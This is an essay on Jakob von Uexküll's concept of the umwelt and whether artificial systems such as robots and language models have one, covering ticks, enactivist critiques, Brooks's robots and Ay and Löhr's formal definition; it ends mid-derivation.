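# The Umwelt of AI Systems: What Artificial Systems Can Perceive and Act On

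## Uexküll's idea of an umwelt, and how AI systems take in data

An umwelt is the part of its surroundings that a creature can perceive and act on, as it appears to the creature. The Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the ordinary German word for "environment" this meaning in the early twentieth century. Animal behaviour researchers still use the term, philosophers debate it, and some researchers now apply it to artificial systems such as language models and image classifiers.

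Uexküll came to the idea through laboratory work on marine animals. He at first expected mechanical principles to explain how they moved and reacted, but by the turn of the century he had given up that hope and come to believe that every living creature inhabits a world of its own (Feiten, 2022, *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*). The philosophical part of the idea came from Immanuel Kant, who had argued that the mind actively shapes what it knows. Uexküll wanted to extend this to the sense organs and to other animals. Some of his other views have aged badly. He rejected Darwin's account of evolution, and he saw the rise of the Nazi party as confirming his theory that a state is an organism.

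In 1934 Uexküll wrote a short book for general readers, now available in English as *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010). In it, he asks the reader to imagine a bubble around each animal in a meadow, containing everything that animal has access to, and then to step inside. From there, many of the meadow's qualities disappear, while others separate and combine in new ways. A person at the meadow's edge, by contrast, sees one place full of flowers and insects and assumes that all the animals live in it.

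In a companion essay he follows a single flower stem through four such bubbles. A girl picks it for a bouquet, an ant walks up it to feed, a cicada larva bores into it for sap to build a foam shelter, and a cow eats it. The girl cannot feel the fine grooves that guide the ant's feet, and the stem's chemistry, which is important to the cow's digestion, plays no part in the ant's life.

### The tick

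To find out what is in an animal's umwelt, Uexküll established which cues the animal responds to and what it then does. He used the tick as an example because biologists already had a nearly complete picture of its life.

After mating, the female tick climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, and a general sensitivity to light in her skin guides her up. She hangs there, and nothing in the forest affects her until a mammal passes. Glands in the mammal's skin give off butyric acid, and its smell makes her let go and fall. If she lands on the animal, she hits its hair, and touch replaces smell as her cue. Touch makes her run about until she reaches a bare patch of skin, where warmth replaces touch and makes her bore in and drink. Afterwards she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

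Each act in this sequence removes the cue that started it and exposes the tick to the next cue. Uexküll stated this as a rule: "The effect mark extinguishes the perception mark." A perception mark is a property the animal uses as a cue, such as the smell. An effect mark is what the animal's act does to the object, such as the collision or the wound. An act can remove a cue because both marks belong to the same object. The tick smells the mammal's glands and lands on its hair, but both are parts of one body, so acting on one part changes what the tick perceives of the rest.

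Uexküll called this loop the functional circle (his translator writes "functional cycle"), in which a perceived cue triggers an act, and the act changes what the animal perceives next. The circle runs partly through the nervous system and partly through the outside world. For example, a tick that falls onto something cold has missed her prey, and she climbs back up to her post. What she does after the fall depends on what she has fallen onto, so she is not playing back three movements in a fixed order.

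Everything an animal perceives makes up its perceptual world, or *Merkwelt*, and everything it does makes up its world of action, or *Wirkwelt*. A tick's *Merkwelt* contains smell, touch and warmth, and its *Wirkwelt* contains dropping, running and boring into skin. Uexküll held that the two form a single closed unit, the umwelt. He therefore denied that plants have one. An oak responds selectively to light, rain and wind, but it has no sense organs or effectors (an effector is anything a creature or system uses to change something outside itself), so no functional circle connects it to anything.

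Uexküll was most struck that, of the hundreds of effects the mammal's body gives off, only three matter to the tick. He thought this limitation useful, because an animal with three cues and three acts can be sure of what to do. It also leaves the tick with long periods in which nothing happens. Uexküll reported that a zoological institute in Rostock had kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years, and he supposed that time stops for a tick waiting that long and resumes when it senses butyric acid.

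The details of Uexküll's tick story need correcting. He puts warmth before touch in one passage and after it in another. He also said ticks have no sense of taste, because in experiments they drank any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane. But in The Transmitter's interview *The secret sensory world of ticks*, the neurobiologist Carola Städele says ticks certainly have receptors for taste, smell, touch and heat. When she exposed ticks to carbon dioxide, which mammals breathe out, they stayed in place and waved their forelegs, which brought more odour to the smell organ there. *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2* adds infrared radiation and vibration to the cues that ambushing ticks detect, and describes the ticks as clinging to a passing host rather than dropping onto it.

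A real tick's umwelt therefore contains much more than three cues. The functional circle still applies, though, and the foreleg-waving is a good example, because the tick responds to one cue with an act whose only effect is to let her perceive others.

An animal's umwelt depends on its current state as well as its sense organs. Brentari (2013), in *How to make worlds with signs*, describes Uexküll's example of a hermit crab that carries sea anemones on its shell for protection. A crab that has lost its anemones plants a new one on its shell. A crab that has also lost its shell tries to crawl inside the anemone, and a starving crab eats it. The crab's eyes and claws and the anemone are the same in all three cases, but the crab treats the anemone as protection, shelter or food depending on its state.

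### Surroundings, niche and mind

An umwelt is easy to confuse with a creature's surroundings (Uexküll's *Umgebung*), which are what an outside observer sees around it. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (Corris, 2020) gives the standard example of people and honeybees, which share one physical world. Bees steer by the ultraviolet patterns on flowers, but ultraviolet light cannot guide anything a person does. Uexküll added that the surroundings a scientist describes are themselves only the human umwelt, so no observer's description is neutral. Instruments still help in practice, since an ultraviolet camera can show a person where the patterns are, though not what they mean to the bee.

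An ecological niche is the set of conditions in which an organism lives and which it partly shapes. Many of these conditions can affect the organism without it perceiving them. An odourless poison on the flower stem may kill the ant, so it is part of the ant's niche but not of its umwelt. Niche and umwelt also differ in scale. *Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) discusses an argument by the cognitive scientists Baggs and Chemero, who describe a physical world, within it the habitat of a species, and within that the umwelt of one individual with its own body, history and skills.

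An umwelt differs from a mind in that it is the world as it appears to the animal, not the processes that produce that appearance. Brentari explains that Uexküll's early work used a separate word, "counterworld", for the pattern of activity that stimuli produce in the nervous system. Uexküll insisted that this pattern need not resemble anything outside, so a triangular arrangement of nerve fibres could stand for a circular object. The animal takes its nerve signals to be properties of things rather than perceiving them as signals, as when a person's sensation of blue becomes the blueness of the sky. The distinction matters for artificial systems because researchers can inspect their internal activity directly and may mistake a description of it for a description of the system's world.

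### An experienced umwelt and a functional one

The definition so far leaves open whether, when butyric acid "figures for" the tick, there is anything it is like for the tick to smell it. Uexküll's writings support two answers. In one passage, he says that he does not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick and only registers that it serves as a cue, and he calls an animal's umwelt "only a piece cut out of its surroundings". Elsewhere he insists that a subject has to notice a stimulus, and that nobody who thinks of living things as mere machines will ever glimpse their worlds.

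Feiten separates two concepts of umwelt. An experienced umwelt is one that there is something it is like to live in. A functional umwelt is the set of distinctions a creature or system can make and use, and ascribing one implies nothing about experience. Feiten attributes the confusion between the two to Uexküll, who studied behaviour from outside as a scientist, imagined the animal's life from inside as a philosopher, and moved between these approaches without telling the reader.

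Feiten thinks that only the experienced umwelt is faithful to Uexküll's project. One of his arguments is that the physical world, as physicists describe it, contains no experience. An umwelt that was just a selection from that world would contain none either, because selecting part of something cannot add what the whole lacks. He concludes that the animal must construct its umwelt. Brentari reaches the same conclusion by arguing that an animal would need access to reality to select from it, and that Uexküll, following Kant, denied that any subject has such access.

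As readings of Uexküll these arguments are convincing. They do not show that the functional concept is confused, and it is a mistake to think of a functional umwelt as nothing more than a selection. An old experiment that Uexküll describes makes the point. Set the two points of a compass a little over a centimetre apart on the back of someone's neck, and the person feels two points. Move them down the back at the same spacing, and they draw together until the person feels one. Nothing has dropped out of the stimulus. The skin of the back groups together places that the skin of the neck keeps apart, and an experimenter can map the grouping by asking "one or two?" without any theory of consciousness. (The person reports a feeling, of course, but an animal trained to respond differently to one point and two would do as well.)

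Most later writers have used the word in the functional sense, as Feiten complains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called an umwelt an engineering concept and compared it to the list of situations that a bank of elevators has to tell apart. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote that a simple robot could have an umwelt and yet experience no world at all. Working biologists mostly need only the functional sense. *A new data-driven paradigm for the study of avian migratory navigation* treats a migrating bird's umwelt as the cues it can sense and the movements it makes in response. *Where Is Ethology Heading?* recommends that anyone designing a test for an animal check that the stimulus falls within its *Merkwelt* and the required response within its *Wirkwelt*.

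The question to ask about an artificial system depends on which sense of "umwelt" is meant. If the functional sense is enough, and even elevators qualify, then it is unsurprising that a language model has an umwelt, and the interesting work is finding out what it contains. If an umwelt has to be experienced, then the claim that a language model has one is among the most contested claims about such models, and listing the distinctions a model makes will not settle it.

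### How AI systems take in data

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, using settings learned in training. Its input must be numbers, and its designers decide how those numbers represent the world.

A language model takes in text as tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, and a fixed list assigns each one a number. The word "meadows" might be split into two tokens, "meadow" and "s", in which case the model would receive their numbers, 51,203 and 82, instead of the seven letters.

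Many vision models divide an image into small squares called patches and treat each one as a unit. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 patches in 14 rows of 14. Each patch contains 768 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so the model may still pick up differences inside a patch, whereas two touches within one small spot on the skin of the back feel like a single touch.

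The model converts each token or patch into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that it uses in its calculations. Training tends to give similar embeddings to things that occur in similar contexts, so "cow" usually ends up nearer to "horse" than to "Thursday". In most current language models, later layers also adjust each embedding based on neighbouring tokens, so "bank" next to "river" gets a different embedding from "bank" next to "loan".

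Language models acquire most of this through training by prediction. Given the words "The tick dropped from the", the model assigns a probability to every token on its list. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's settings to make that token a little more probable. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. At this stage the model's predictions don't affect the text that comes next, so there is no functional circle. Once the trained model is writing, each token it produces becomes part of its input. This is a loop of some kind, but unlike a tick's loop, which runs through a mammal, it need not run through anything outside the computer.

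A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, sound or DNA sequence. Developers train a text-only model on text alone, and a multimodal model on two or more modalities. A text-only model's training data may include thousands of sentences containing the word "cuckoo" but no recording of the bird's call.

Models can also use tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software around the model recognises and runs it, and the result goes back to the model as further input. For example, a model asked about tomorrow's weather might write a request to a forecasting service and get back "rain, 14 degrees". The service is then an observation channel, which is any route by which data reach a system, such as a prompt or a screenshot. If the model instead writes a command to delete a file, the tool works as an effector, because it changes something outside the model.

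Uexküll had to infer from an animal's behaviour what it could distinguish. Researchers can study a neural network's behaviour too, but they can also examine its internal activity. One tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on that activity. To test whether a model registers the tense of a sentence, researchers record its activity on a few thousand sentences labelled past or present, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe sorts these well, the activity carries information about tense. The model may not use that information, however, and a functional umwelt includes only distinctions that a system can both make and use.

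A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to one kind of input, such as French text on any subject. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and observe how the output changes. If suppressing the French feature makes the model answer French questions in English, that is better evidence that the model uses the feature than any probe can give. Probing a model and identifying its features both examine what Uexküll would have called the counterworld. Researchers need a behavioural test like this one to show that something in the counterworld is also part of the umwelt.

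### Two questions

Views on artificial umwelten differ first on what it takes to have an umwelt. Uexküll would have said that no machine has one. At the other extreme, in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) ascribe an umwelt to artificial neural networks in general. They hold that a network's architecture, training data and learning objective determine its umwelt, much as an animal's body and way of life determine the animal's. Authors between these extremes require a loop of sensing and acting, which can be defined mathematically, but care little whether the system in it is alive.

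The other question, which arises even for people who agree to speak only of functional umwelten, is how much the form of a system's input shapes its concepts. Bosch and colleagues argue against what they call universality, the view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same internal picture of the world, whether they learn from text, from images or through a body. They expect systems to share concepts only where their inputs, tasks and other constraints overlap. For example, one model might receive only sentences about flowers and another only photographs of them. If universality is right, the differences in how they represent a flower should shrink as both models improve. On Bosch and colleagues' view, some differences will remain, and knowing each model's inputs should help to predict which.

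## The view that only living things have an umwelt

Uexküll denied that machines have an umwelt and explained why in the foreword to his 1934 book. He saw machines as aids for people. Trains and factory equipment help people to act, and telescopes and microphones help them to perceive. Biologists who think of animals as machines therefore treat an animal as a set of such aids joined by a control device. Uexküll objected that this picture leaves out the user. A telescope needs an astronomer to look through it, and he thought eyes and legs likewise need a subject who perceives and acts with them. He called this subject the "machine operator" and located it in the animal's own organs.

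Uexküll's other writings make the idea of an operator inside the organs more concrete by contrasting organisms with machines. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) collects several of his examples. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs first, then fits them together around a centre. A newt grows outwards from a single cell, forming new organs. The watch runs by rules that its maker built in, and only a person can change those rules or mend the watch. The newt carries its own rule, along with living material that it can use to repair itself. Uexküll concluded that machines act according to plans, whereas organisms are plans in action.

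By these standards, a language model with tools is an elaborate aid. It has ways to perceive, such as a search engine, ways to act, such as a command that deletes a file, and a control device that joins them. Uexküll accused the machine theorists of mistaking this combination for an animal. The model's users are the person who typed the request and the company that trained the model. Thomas Sebeok, a theorist of signs, took a similar view in *A Sign is Just a Sign*, writing that only living things "and their inanimate extensions" take part in sign processes. The search results would then belong to the user's umwelt, just as the moons of Jupiter belong to the astronomer's umwelt and not to the telescope's.

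The comparison with a watch fits a language model less well, because training, rather than an engineer, produced the rules by which the model continues a sentence. Ziemke and Sharkey saw the same difficulty in the learning robots of the 1990s. The robots' reactions depended on their own histories. Some of their control systems also divided from one mechanism into several during training, which is closer to how a newt develops than to how a watchmaker builds a watch.

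Ziemke and Sharkey still saw a difference between animals and robots, which they illustrated with crickets. A female cricket walks towards the male's song, and engineers have built a robot that does the same. The cricket does this to mate, but the robot gains nothing from finding a male, so its behaviour has a point only for the people watching it. Those people also decide when the robot's training starts and whether it has succeeded.

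### Emmeche's case against robots

Claus Emmeche gave the fullest defence of this view in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (2001). Emmeche, a theorist of biosemiotics (the study of how living things use signs), defines an umwelt as something a creature experiences. He therefore asks whether a robot can experience an umwelt, and he starts with the case that it can.

His example is Elmer, a wheeled machine that the physiologist W. Grey Walter built around 1950. Elmer had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two radio valves that served as nerve cells. It roamed in the dark, headed for moderate light and turned away from bright light. When its batteries ran low, bright light stopped repelling it, and it drove into its lit "kennel" to recharge. The argument is that an umwelt requires only a functional circle between sensors and motors, and Elmer has one, just as a tick does. The conclusion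 is that Elmer has an umwelt and that there must be something it is like to be Elmer.

People who answer "no" accept that Elmer contains a feedback loop, but they deny that such a loop gives an umwelt its felt character. They think an animal's loop belongs to a creature that is already an active subject, and that its signals are signs for that subject, whereas Elmer has no subject for its signals to be signs for. Emmeche leans towards this answer, but he admits that people's intuitions differ and may mislead them, so he also gives reasons.

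If an umwelt exists only for the subject who experiences it, nobody can find it by describing an animal's habitat, nervous system or behaviour from outside. A complete wiring diagram of the robot tortoise Elmer would therefore not show that Elmer has an umwelt, and a list of every feature inside a language model would not show that the model has one.

Emmeche also argues that signs have a felt quality, an idea he takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. When a mouse notices a hawk's shadow, the shadow is a single event, it belongs to a general type (danger), and it feels a certain way to the mouse. Peirce held that every sign of a general type includes the other two aspects, so a device that only sorted shadows into types would not be using signs in the full sense. A language model can sort things into types and continue a story about a frightened mouse, but for Emmeche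 it would also matter whether the word "hawk" feels like anything to the model. Measuring distances between embeddings does not help answer that question.

The material may matter too. Emmeche had argued earlier that the sign processes inside a cell depend on the cell's particular molecules and cannot run on anything else. Engineers, by contrast, can move a language model from one kind of chip to another and get much the same text. But Emmeche does not rule out artificial umwelten. He doubts that a device could have felt signs, but says this depends on its materials and organisation. If its signs influenced one another in a self-organising way, with the flexibility of living tissue, he finds it hard to see why they should not be genuine signs with a felt quality. The device might then have an umwelt if those signs also formed a single, coherent experience like ours. He gives no test for either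 condition, so they are hard to apply. They do commit him to judging a machine by what goes on inside it, even though somebody built it.

Emmeche's argument about knowledge bears most directly on language models. Only the owner of an umwelt knows it directly, so people have to infer by analogy that other creatures have one. A person knows that she has a mind, sees that other people resemble her, and concludes that they have minds too. The same reasoning extends to dogs and, less securely, to snakes. Biology supports it, because bird and human brains do similar jobs and also descend from the nervous system of a common ancestor. A robot has no such ancestry, and Emmeche thinks the analogy fails as well, because people are not machines.

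Training on human text can explain why a language model writes about pain and boredom much as people do. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that such a model can organise its words about mothers, mice or forests only in the way that human texts provide. The resemblance is therefore not a good reason to believe that the model has an experienced umwelt, though this does not show that the model lacks one. The model shares no ancestor with us, but neither would a creature from another planet, and few people would conclude that such a creature felt nothing. Emmeche concludes only that these arguments do not warrant the inference that a robot has an umwelt.

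Emmeche's boldest suggestion is that experience affects behaviour. If an animal's experienced umwelt helps to organise its movements, perhaps only systems that have one can move as gracefully as higher animals do. He calls this claim unproven and perhaps unverifiable. In 2001 he wrote that no robot had even a tiny part of the grace with which a person catches a ball on a tennis court. Robots can now do backflips and play table tennis against people, so unless those robots have experiences, such skills do not require them.

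### Growing up and staying alive

Elmer could not learn, but Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, imagines a robot that can, and asks whether it could acquire an umwelt by growing up among people. The robot looks like a child and learns the names of its owners' family, their dog and the objects in their house. It picks up more words from the neighbours' children without its owners' knowledge, and perhaps it goes to school. Eventually nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. It then seems stubborn to insist that its words mean something only to the family.

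Ziemke insists on it anyway, partly because of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and so gives sensible answers he doesn't understand. Computer programs also follow formal rules, and Searle held that putting one inside a robot would not make it understand the symbols it handles. Ziemke acknowledges that others reject this argument. He also contrasts the robot child's body with an animal's. An animal's body and nervous system develop together from one cell, and its brain tracks its limbs through constant signals from muscles and joints. The robot child's software develops, but its body never grows and does little more than carry data in and out.

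Ziemke concluded that such a robot probably could not behave like a human, and that even if it did, it would be unlikely to have a human-like mind. The prediction about behaviour has proved wrong for language models, at least in conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that people can no longer tell whether they are having an ordinary conversation with a language model or with another person. The conclusion about minds still holds, and it fits a language model even better than a robot. The same model can run on a thousand computers at once, so when it writes "I am cold", the sentence does not refer to any particular body.

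Ziemke thought a better route to an artificial mind would start with autopoiesis. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used this word for how a living system produces and maintains itself, as a cell makes the membrane that holds it together. An artificial system of this kind would probably be nothing like a human being, but Ziemke saw no reason to think it impossible.

The argument for linking self-maintenance with meaning comes from enactivism, the view that minds arise from the work organisms do to stay alive. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue that a loop of sensing and acting is necessary for a meaningful world but not sufficient. A thermostat has such a loop, but somebody else chose the temperature it maintains. Engineers cannot solve this problem by adding motives. One experimental robot had two extra inputs that stood for hunger and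 thirst. They changed what the robot did, but they were numbers that only their labels connected to hunger and thirst.

According to Froese and Ziemke, such machines have nothing at stake. They take the point from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with homing torpedoes. A torpedo exists whether or not its guidance system is running, but an organism has to keep rebuilding itself through metabolism, and if it stops for good, it no longer exists. That gives the organism its own standard by which things can go well or badly. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive, and poison is bad because it breaks the bacterium down. Elmer fails this test despite its trips to the kennel, because it still exists when its batteries run flat and can run again once somebody charges them.

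Emmeche and the enactivists disagree about which living things qualify. For enactivists, a bacterium is a model case of a creature with concerns of its own. Emmeche follows Uexküll's son Thure in denying a genuine umwelt to single-celled organisms such as protozoa, because they have no nervous system. If he is right, being alive is necessary for an umwelt but not sufficient.

### The enactive test applied to language models

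Barandiaran and Almendros apply the enactive test to language models in detail. They require an agent to produce and sustain itself, to get its norms from that process, and to be the source of its interactions with its environment.

A language model does not sustain itself. Engineers build it and keep its computers running, and answering a question leaves its settings unchanged. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the individual would be, since it could be the text in process, the fixed operations that transform that text or the underlying hardware, among other candidates. The model's norms are not its own either. Engineers choose the penalty for a wrong prediction during training, and the model does not risk falling apart if it answers badly.

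A model can partly meet the requirement to be the source of its own interactions. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt. But if developers give it stored notes, plans and tools, its own output shapes much of what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never realises its mistakes unless somebody prompts it to look, but developers now train models to work through problems step by step, and these models often catch and correct their own errors. This would not change their verdict, because developers rewarded the checking and a model still has nothing to lose if its work is wrong. On the enactive view, better tools and longer tasks can make a model more independent of its user without giving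 it a world that matters to it.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a chatbot as a "library-that-talks" and think its user supplies part of what makes the exchange feel like a conversation. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) similarly argues that people do make sense of things by talking with a language model, but that they and the model divide the work of keeping the conversation going differently than two people would.

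The enactive test does not require carbon chemistry. Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can also sustain itself, through the actions that maintain those habits. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a proposal to build artificial agents on this principle, with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting that could ground values and norms. Present language models don't depend on use in this way. Their weights can be stored on a disk for ten years without changing, whereas a person's French fades without practice.

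### Does the case assume its conclusion?

Emmeche himself raises an objection to this view. People who hold it seem to place the criterion for an umwelt inside the organism, as a hidden capacity that only living things have. They offer no behavioural test for it, so a critic can complain that they have restated an intuition instead of arguing for it. Emmeche grants that this is fair "in a sense", but replies that the critic also assumes something, that only what outsiders can observe counts as a criterion. Phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience from the first-person point of view, do not accept that assumption. He adds that a feedback loop can hardly be enough for an umwelt, since even the governor of a steam engine has such a loop.

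This reply gives good reason to doubt that behaviour settles the matter, but no reason to think that only living things have the hidden capacity. Emmeche's points about subjects and felt signs do not help, because they concern what an experienced umwelt is rather than which things have one. His points about material and ancestry do bear on which things have one, but they justify only doubt that machines do.

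Enactivists are in a stronger position because self-maintenance is an observable difference, but they still have to justify inferring experience from it. Jonas wrote that when something exists by constantly regenerating itself, "we impute concern" to it. But Froese and Ziemke object to imputing concern from outside when people do it to thermostats. It may be more justified for a bacterium, but whether sugar feels good to the bacterium is still an open question, as is whether a word feels like anything to a language model.

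The semiotician Nöth (2001), in *Semiosis and the Umwelt of a robot*, took up Emmeche's question in the same volume of *Semiotica*. As Ziemke reports, Nöth found four similarities between robots and organisms: both sense only part of their surroundings, process stimuli selectively, can represent their umwelt internally, and have parts for perceiving and parts for acting. He thought these similarities supported the idea that robots have an umwelt in Uexküll's sense. But he also held that a robot's goals come from the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on, so its signs ultimately refer to purposes outside it.

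The argument from goals is weaker than it looks, because a tick does not choose its goal of feeding on blood either. In *UMWELTS and Artificial Devices*, his reply to Emmeche, the Brazilian engineer Ricardo Gudwin observed that natural selection gives organisms their objectives, as designers give robots theirs. If goals that come from outside do not count, then animals' goals would not count. Nöth could answer that the tick dies if it never feeds, whereas the robot loses nothing by failing. But that is the enactive argument, which does not depend on where the goal came from.

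Gudwin objects mainly that Emmeche's definition excludes robots from the start because it mentions organisms, sense organs and biological needs. He replaces these with systems, sensing and acting devices, and internal objectives. He also distinguishes an umwelt from a system's internal representation of it. If a robot that detects only green is in a room of red and green boxes, its umwelt, according to Gudwin, is the green boxes, whether or not it stores any record of them. Every robot with sensors therefore has an umwelt, though some have no representation of it. Gudwin agrees with Emmeche that organisms have some property that machines lack, but he does not think an umwelt depends on it.

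Gudwin is right that a definition should not settle the question, and robots do have functional umwelten. But he holds that the umwelt exists in the world regardless of what the robot does. This view leaves out the grouping that a creature contributes, as when two nearby touches on the back feel like one. It also leaves out Emmeche's question of whether a robot experiences anything. Gudwin keeps the word "phenomenal" in his new definition, but the room of boxes could not show whether green looks like anything to the robot.

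## The view that a loop of sensing and acting is enough

Engineers began to borrow Uexküll's terms in the 1980s, mostly to ask what a robot can detect and do, not whether it experiences anything. Their work led to a functional view, on which a system has an umwelt if its sensors and effectors form a loop that picks out some differences in the world and ignores others. It doesn't matter what the system is made of, who built it or whether it can die.

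### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was one of the first computer scientists to use Uexküll's ideas. *The Relevance of Umwelt Theory in Embodied Artificial Intelligence Research* (Yazıcı, 2018) dates his first writing on the *Merkwelt*, the world as a creature perceives it, to 1986. At the time, a typical robot had programs that turned camera images into symbols such as "chair" and "table", and a central program that reasoned with those symbols. Brooks objected that the symbols came from how people perceive a room. A robot with different sensors would have a different *Merkwelt*, and there was no reason to assume it would include chairs.

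Brooks built his robots without a central description of the world. They connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, some of which could interrupt others, and they took new readings instead of consulting a stored model. "The world is its own best model," he wrote. Kirsh (1991) replied in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that a creature whose senses suit its task can cope with fairly complicated surroundings without concepts, but only up to a point. That limits how intelligent such a robot can be, but the robot can still have a functional umwelt, which requires only that it respond to some differences and not others.

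In his 2017 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, Brooks prefers the word *Merkwelt* to *Umwelt* because it lets him discuss what a creature can sense without discussing consciousness, which he was fairly sure no robot yet had. He also thinks that engineers can, in theory, know a robot's *Merkwelt* completely. They chose the robot's sensors and can trace where each reading goes, whereas biologists have to work out an animal's senses from its anatomy and from experiments. He makes an exception for some AI techniques, which leave it unclear how the robot interprets its readings. Language models fall under this exception, since their developers know the input format exactly but can't tell from it which differences in the input a model uses.

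His main example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner sold by iRobot, a company he cofounded. Early Roombas could sense bumps, drops in the floor, certain infrared beams, their own battery voltage and a full dirt bin. When the tassels of a rug wound around the brushes, the robot strained until the high current in its motors triggered a shutoff. Later Roombas responded to a heavy load on the brushes by running them backwards, which freed the tassels. Tassels had always affected the robot, but now it could detect a tangle and act on it. It still did not record where the tassels were, so it could drive into them again on its next pass.

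### A lawnmower's world

*Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* (Soma and Herstad, 2018) gives a fuller description of this kind, about a robotic lawnmower whose owners called it Roberto. A boundary wire runs around the edge of the lawn, and a guide wire leads out from the charging station. Roberto wanders irregularly until it reaches the boundary or hits something, then turns and heads off in another direction. It also responds to its battery level and to a clock, and its blades stop if someone lifts the mower.

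A person in the garden sees trees, chairs and flowerpots. Soma and Herstad write that the mower encounters only "crash-objects", because it detects obstacles only by hitting them and reacts to them all the same way. Between crashes, its world contains no objects. The guide wire is always on the lawn, but the mower responds to it only when travelling to or from the charging station. The mower's umwelt therefore depends on its state, as the hermit crab's does.

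In late summer, apples fall onto the lawn. Roberto's sensors cannot detect them, so it drives over them, its blades jam, and it shuts down until somebody frees it. The mower acts on the apple without perceiving it, so no functional circle connects the two. Roberto also gets stuck on a small hill when the grass is wet. Uexküll claimed that every animal fits its own world with equal completeness, but Soma and Herstad conclude that this does not hold for Roberto.

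The contrast with animals is less sharp than that suggests, since an ant can die from an odourless poison outside its umwelt. Still, the description helps to predict where the mower will fail, without any claim about experience. Soma and Herstad deny that present robots are subjects and say that they use words like "perceive" for robots only as metaphors.

### Ay and Löhr's definition

Soma and Herstad worked out Roberto's umwelt informally, from its sensors and behaviour. The mathematicians Nihat Ay and Wolfgang Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, gave a general definition. They start from a loop with four parts: the world, the agent's sensors, the agent's internal state and its actuators (their word for effectors). At each moment, each part is in some state, and four mechanisms connect them:

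- The sensor mechanism, β, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state of the world.
- The agent's own dynamics, φ, give its next internal state, based on its last one and the new reading.
- The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each internal state.
- The world's dynamics, α, give the probability of each next world state, based on the present one and the agent's action.

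Because the mechanisms are probabilities, the definition allows for sensors that sometimes misread and actions that sometimes fail. The world states are those an outside observer can tell apart, and any two that the agent has no way to tell apart belong to the same class.

Ay and Löhr then define a distinction as a set of world states for which knowing the class is always enough to tell whether the world is in the set. Each class is a distinction, and so is any combination of classes. With *n* classes there are 2ⁿ distinctions, since each class can be in or out of the set. Two distinctions always exist but carry no information, because the world is always in the set of all world states and never in the empty set.

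The umwelt is the whole collection of distinctions. This collection is a sigma-algebra, which means that it meets three conditions. It contains the empty set. If it contains a set, it also contains the set of everything outside it, so an agent that can tell when type is red can also tell when it isn't. If it contains every set in a sequence, it also contains their union. A list of the classes carries the same information as the collection of distinctions when there are finitely many classes, but it can carry less when there are infinitely many, so Ay and Löhr define the umwelt by the distinctions.

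This definition doesn't require a physical world or a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as environments for agents. In *Situating AI Agents in their World*, Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025) built language-model agents that each perceive and change only one version of a shared document.

Text provides a simple example. Suppose that a page contains one sentence, in either black or red and in either large or small type. That makes four world states: small black, large black, small red and large red. How many distinctions a reader can make among them depends on its observation channel:

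| What the reader receives | Classes | Distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 (all four states together) | 2 |
| Plain text and a tool that reports type size | 2 (small, large) | 4 |
| A full-colour screenshot | 4 (each state by itself) | 16 |

The reader of plain text has only the two distinctions that carry no information. The reader with the size tool can also tell large from small. The sixteen distinctions available from the screenshot include "red", "red and large", and "red or large but not both". (This assumes that the reader's sensors preserve everything in the screenshot.)

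A tool that reported colour instead of size would also give four distinctions, but the two readers would share only the empty set and the set of all states. The number of distinctions therefore measures how finely a reader divides the world states, but not which differences it detects. It also depends on which states the observer chose to list. If the observer also included two possible typefaces for the sentence, there would be eight world states, and the screenshot would give 256 distinctions while plain text would still give two.

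If one sensor detects red type and another detects large type, it follows logically that the type is both red and large when both respond. Ay and Löhr caution, however, that there may be no part of the agent that combines the two responses.

### How acting adds distinctions

Animals often act in order to perceive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of moving one's head to resolve an ambiguity in a scene. It argues that mainstream AI largely neglects this because it treats perception as a step before action. Ay and Löhr's Lemma 1 shows precisely how acting can add distinctions.

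The lemma builds up the distinctions in rounds. The first round, *D*₀, contains the distinctions that the sensors make directly. For the next round, take each possible action and work out how likely it is to lead from each world state into each set in *D*₀. If these probabilities differ for two world states, then those states belong in different classes, even if the sensors respond to both in the same way. The same step then applies to the new sets, and so on. In symbols:

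*D*₀ = σ(β)

*D*ₙ = σ(αₐ(·; *B*) for every action *a* and every set *B* in *D*ₙ₋₁)

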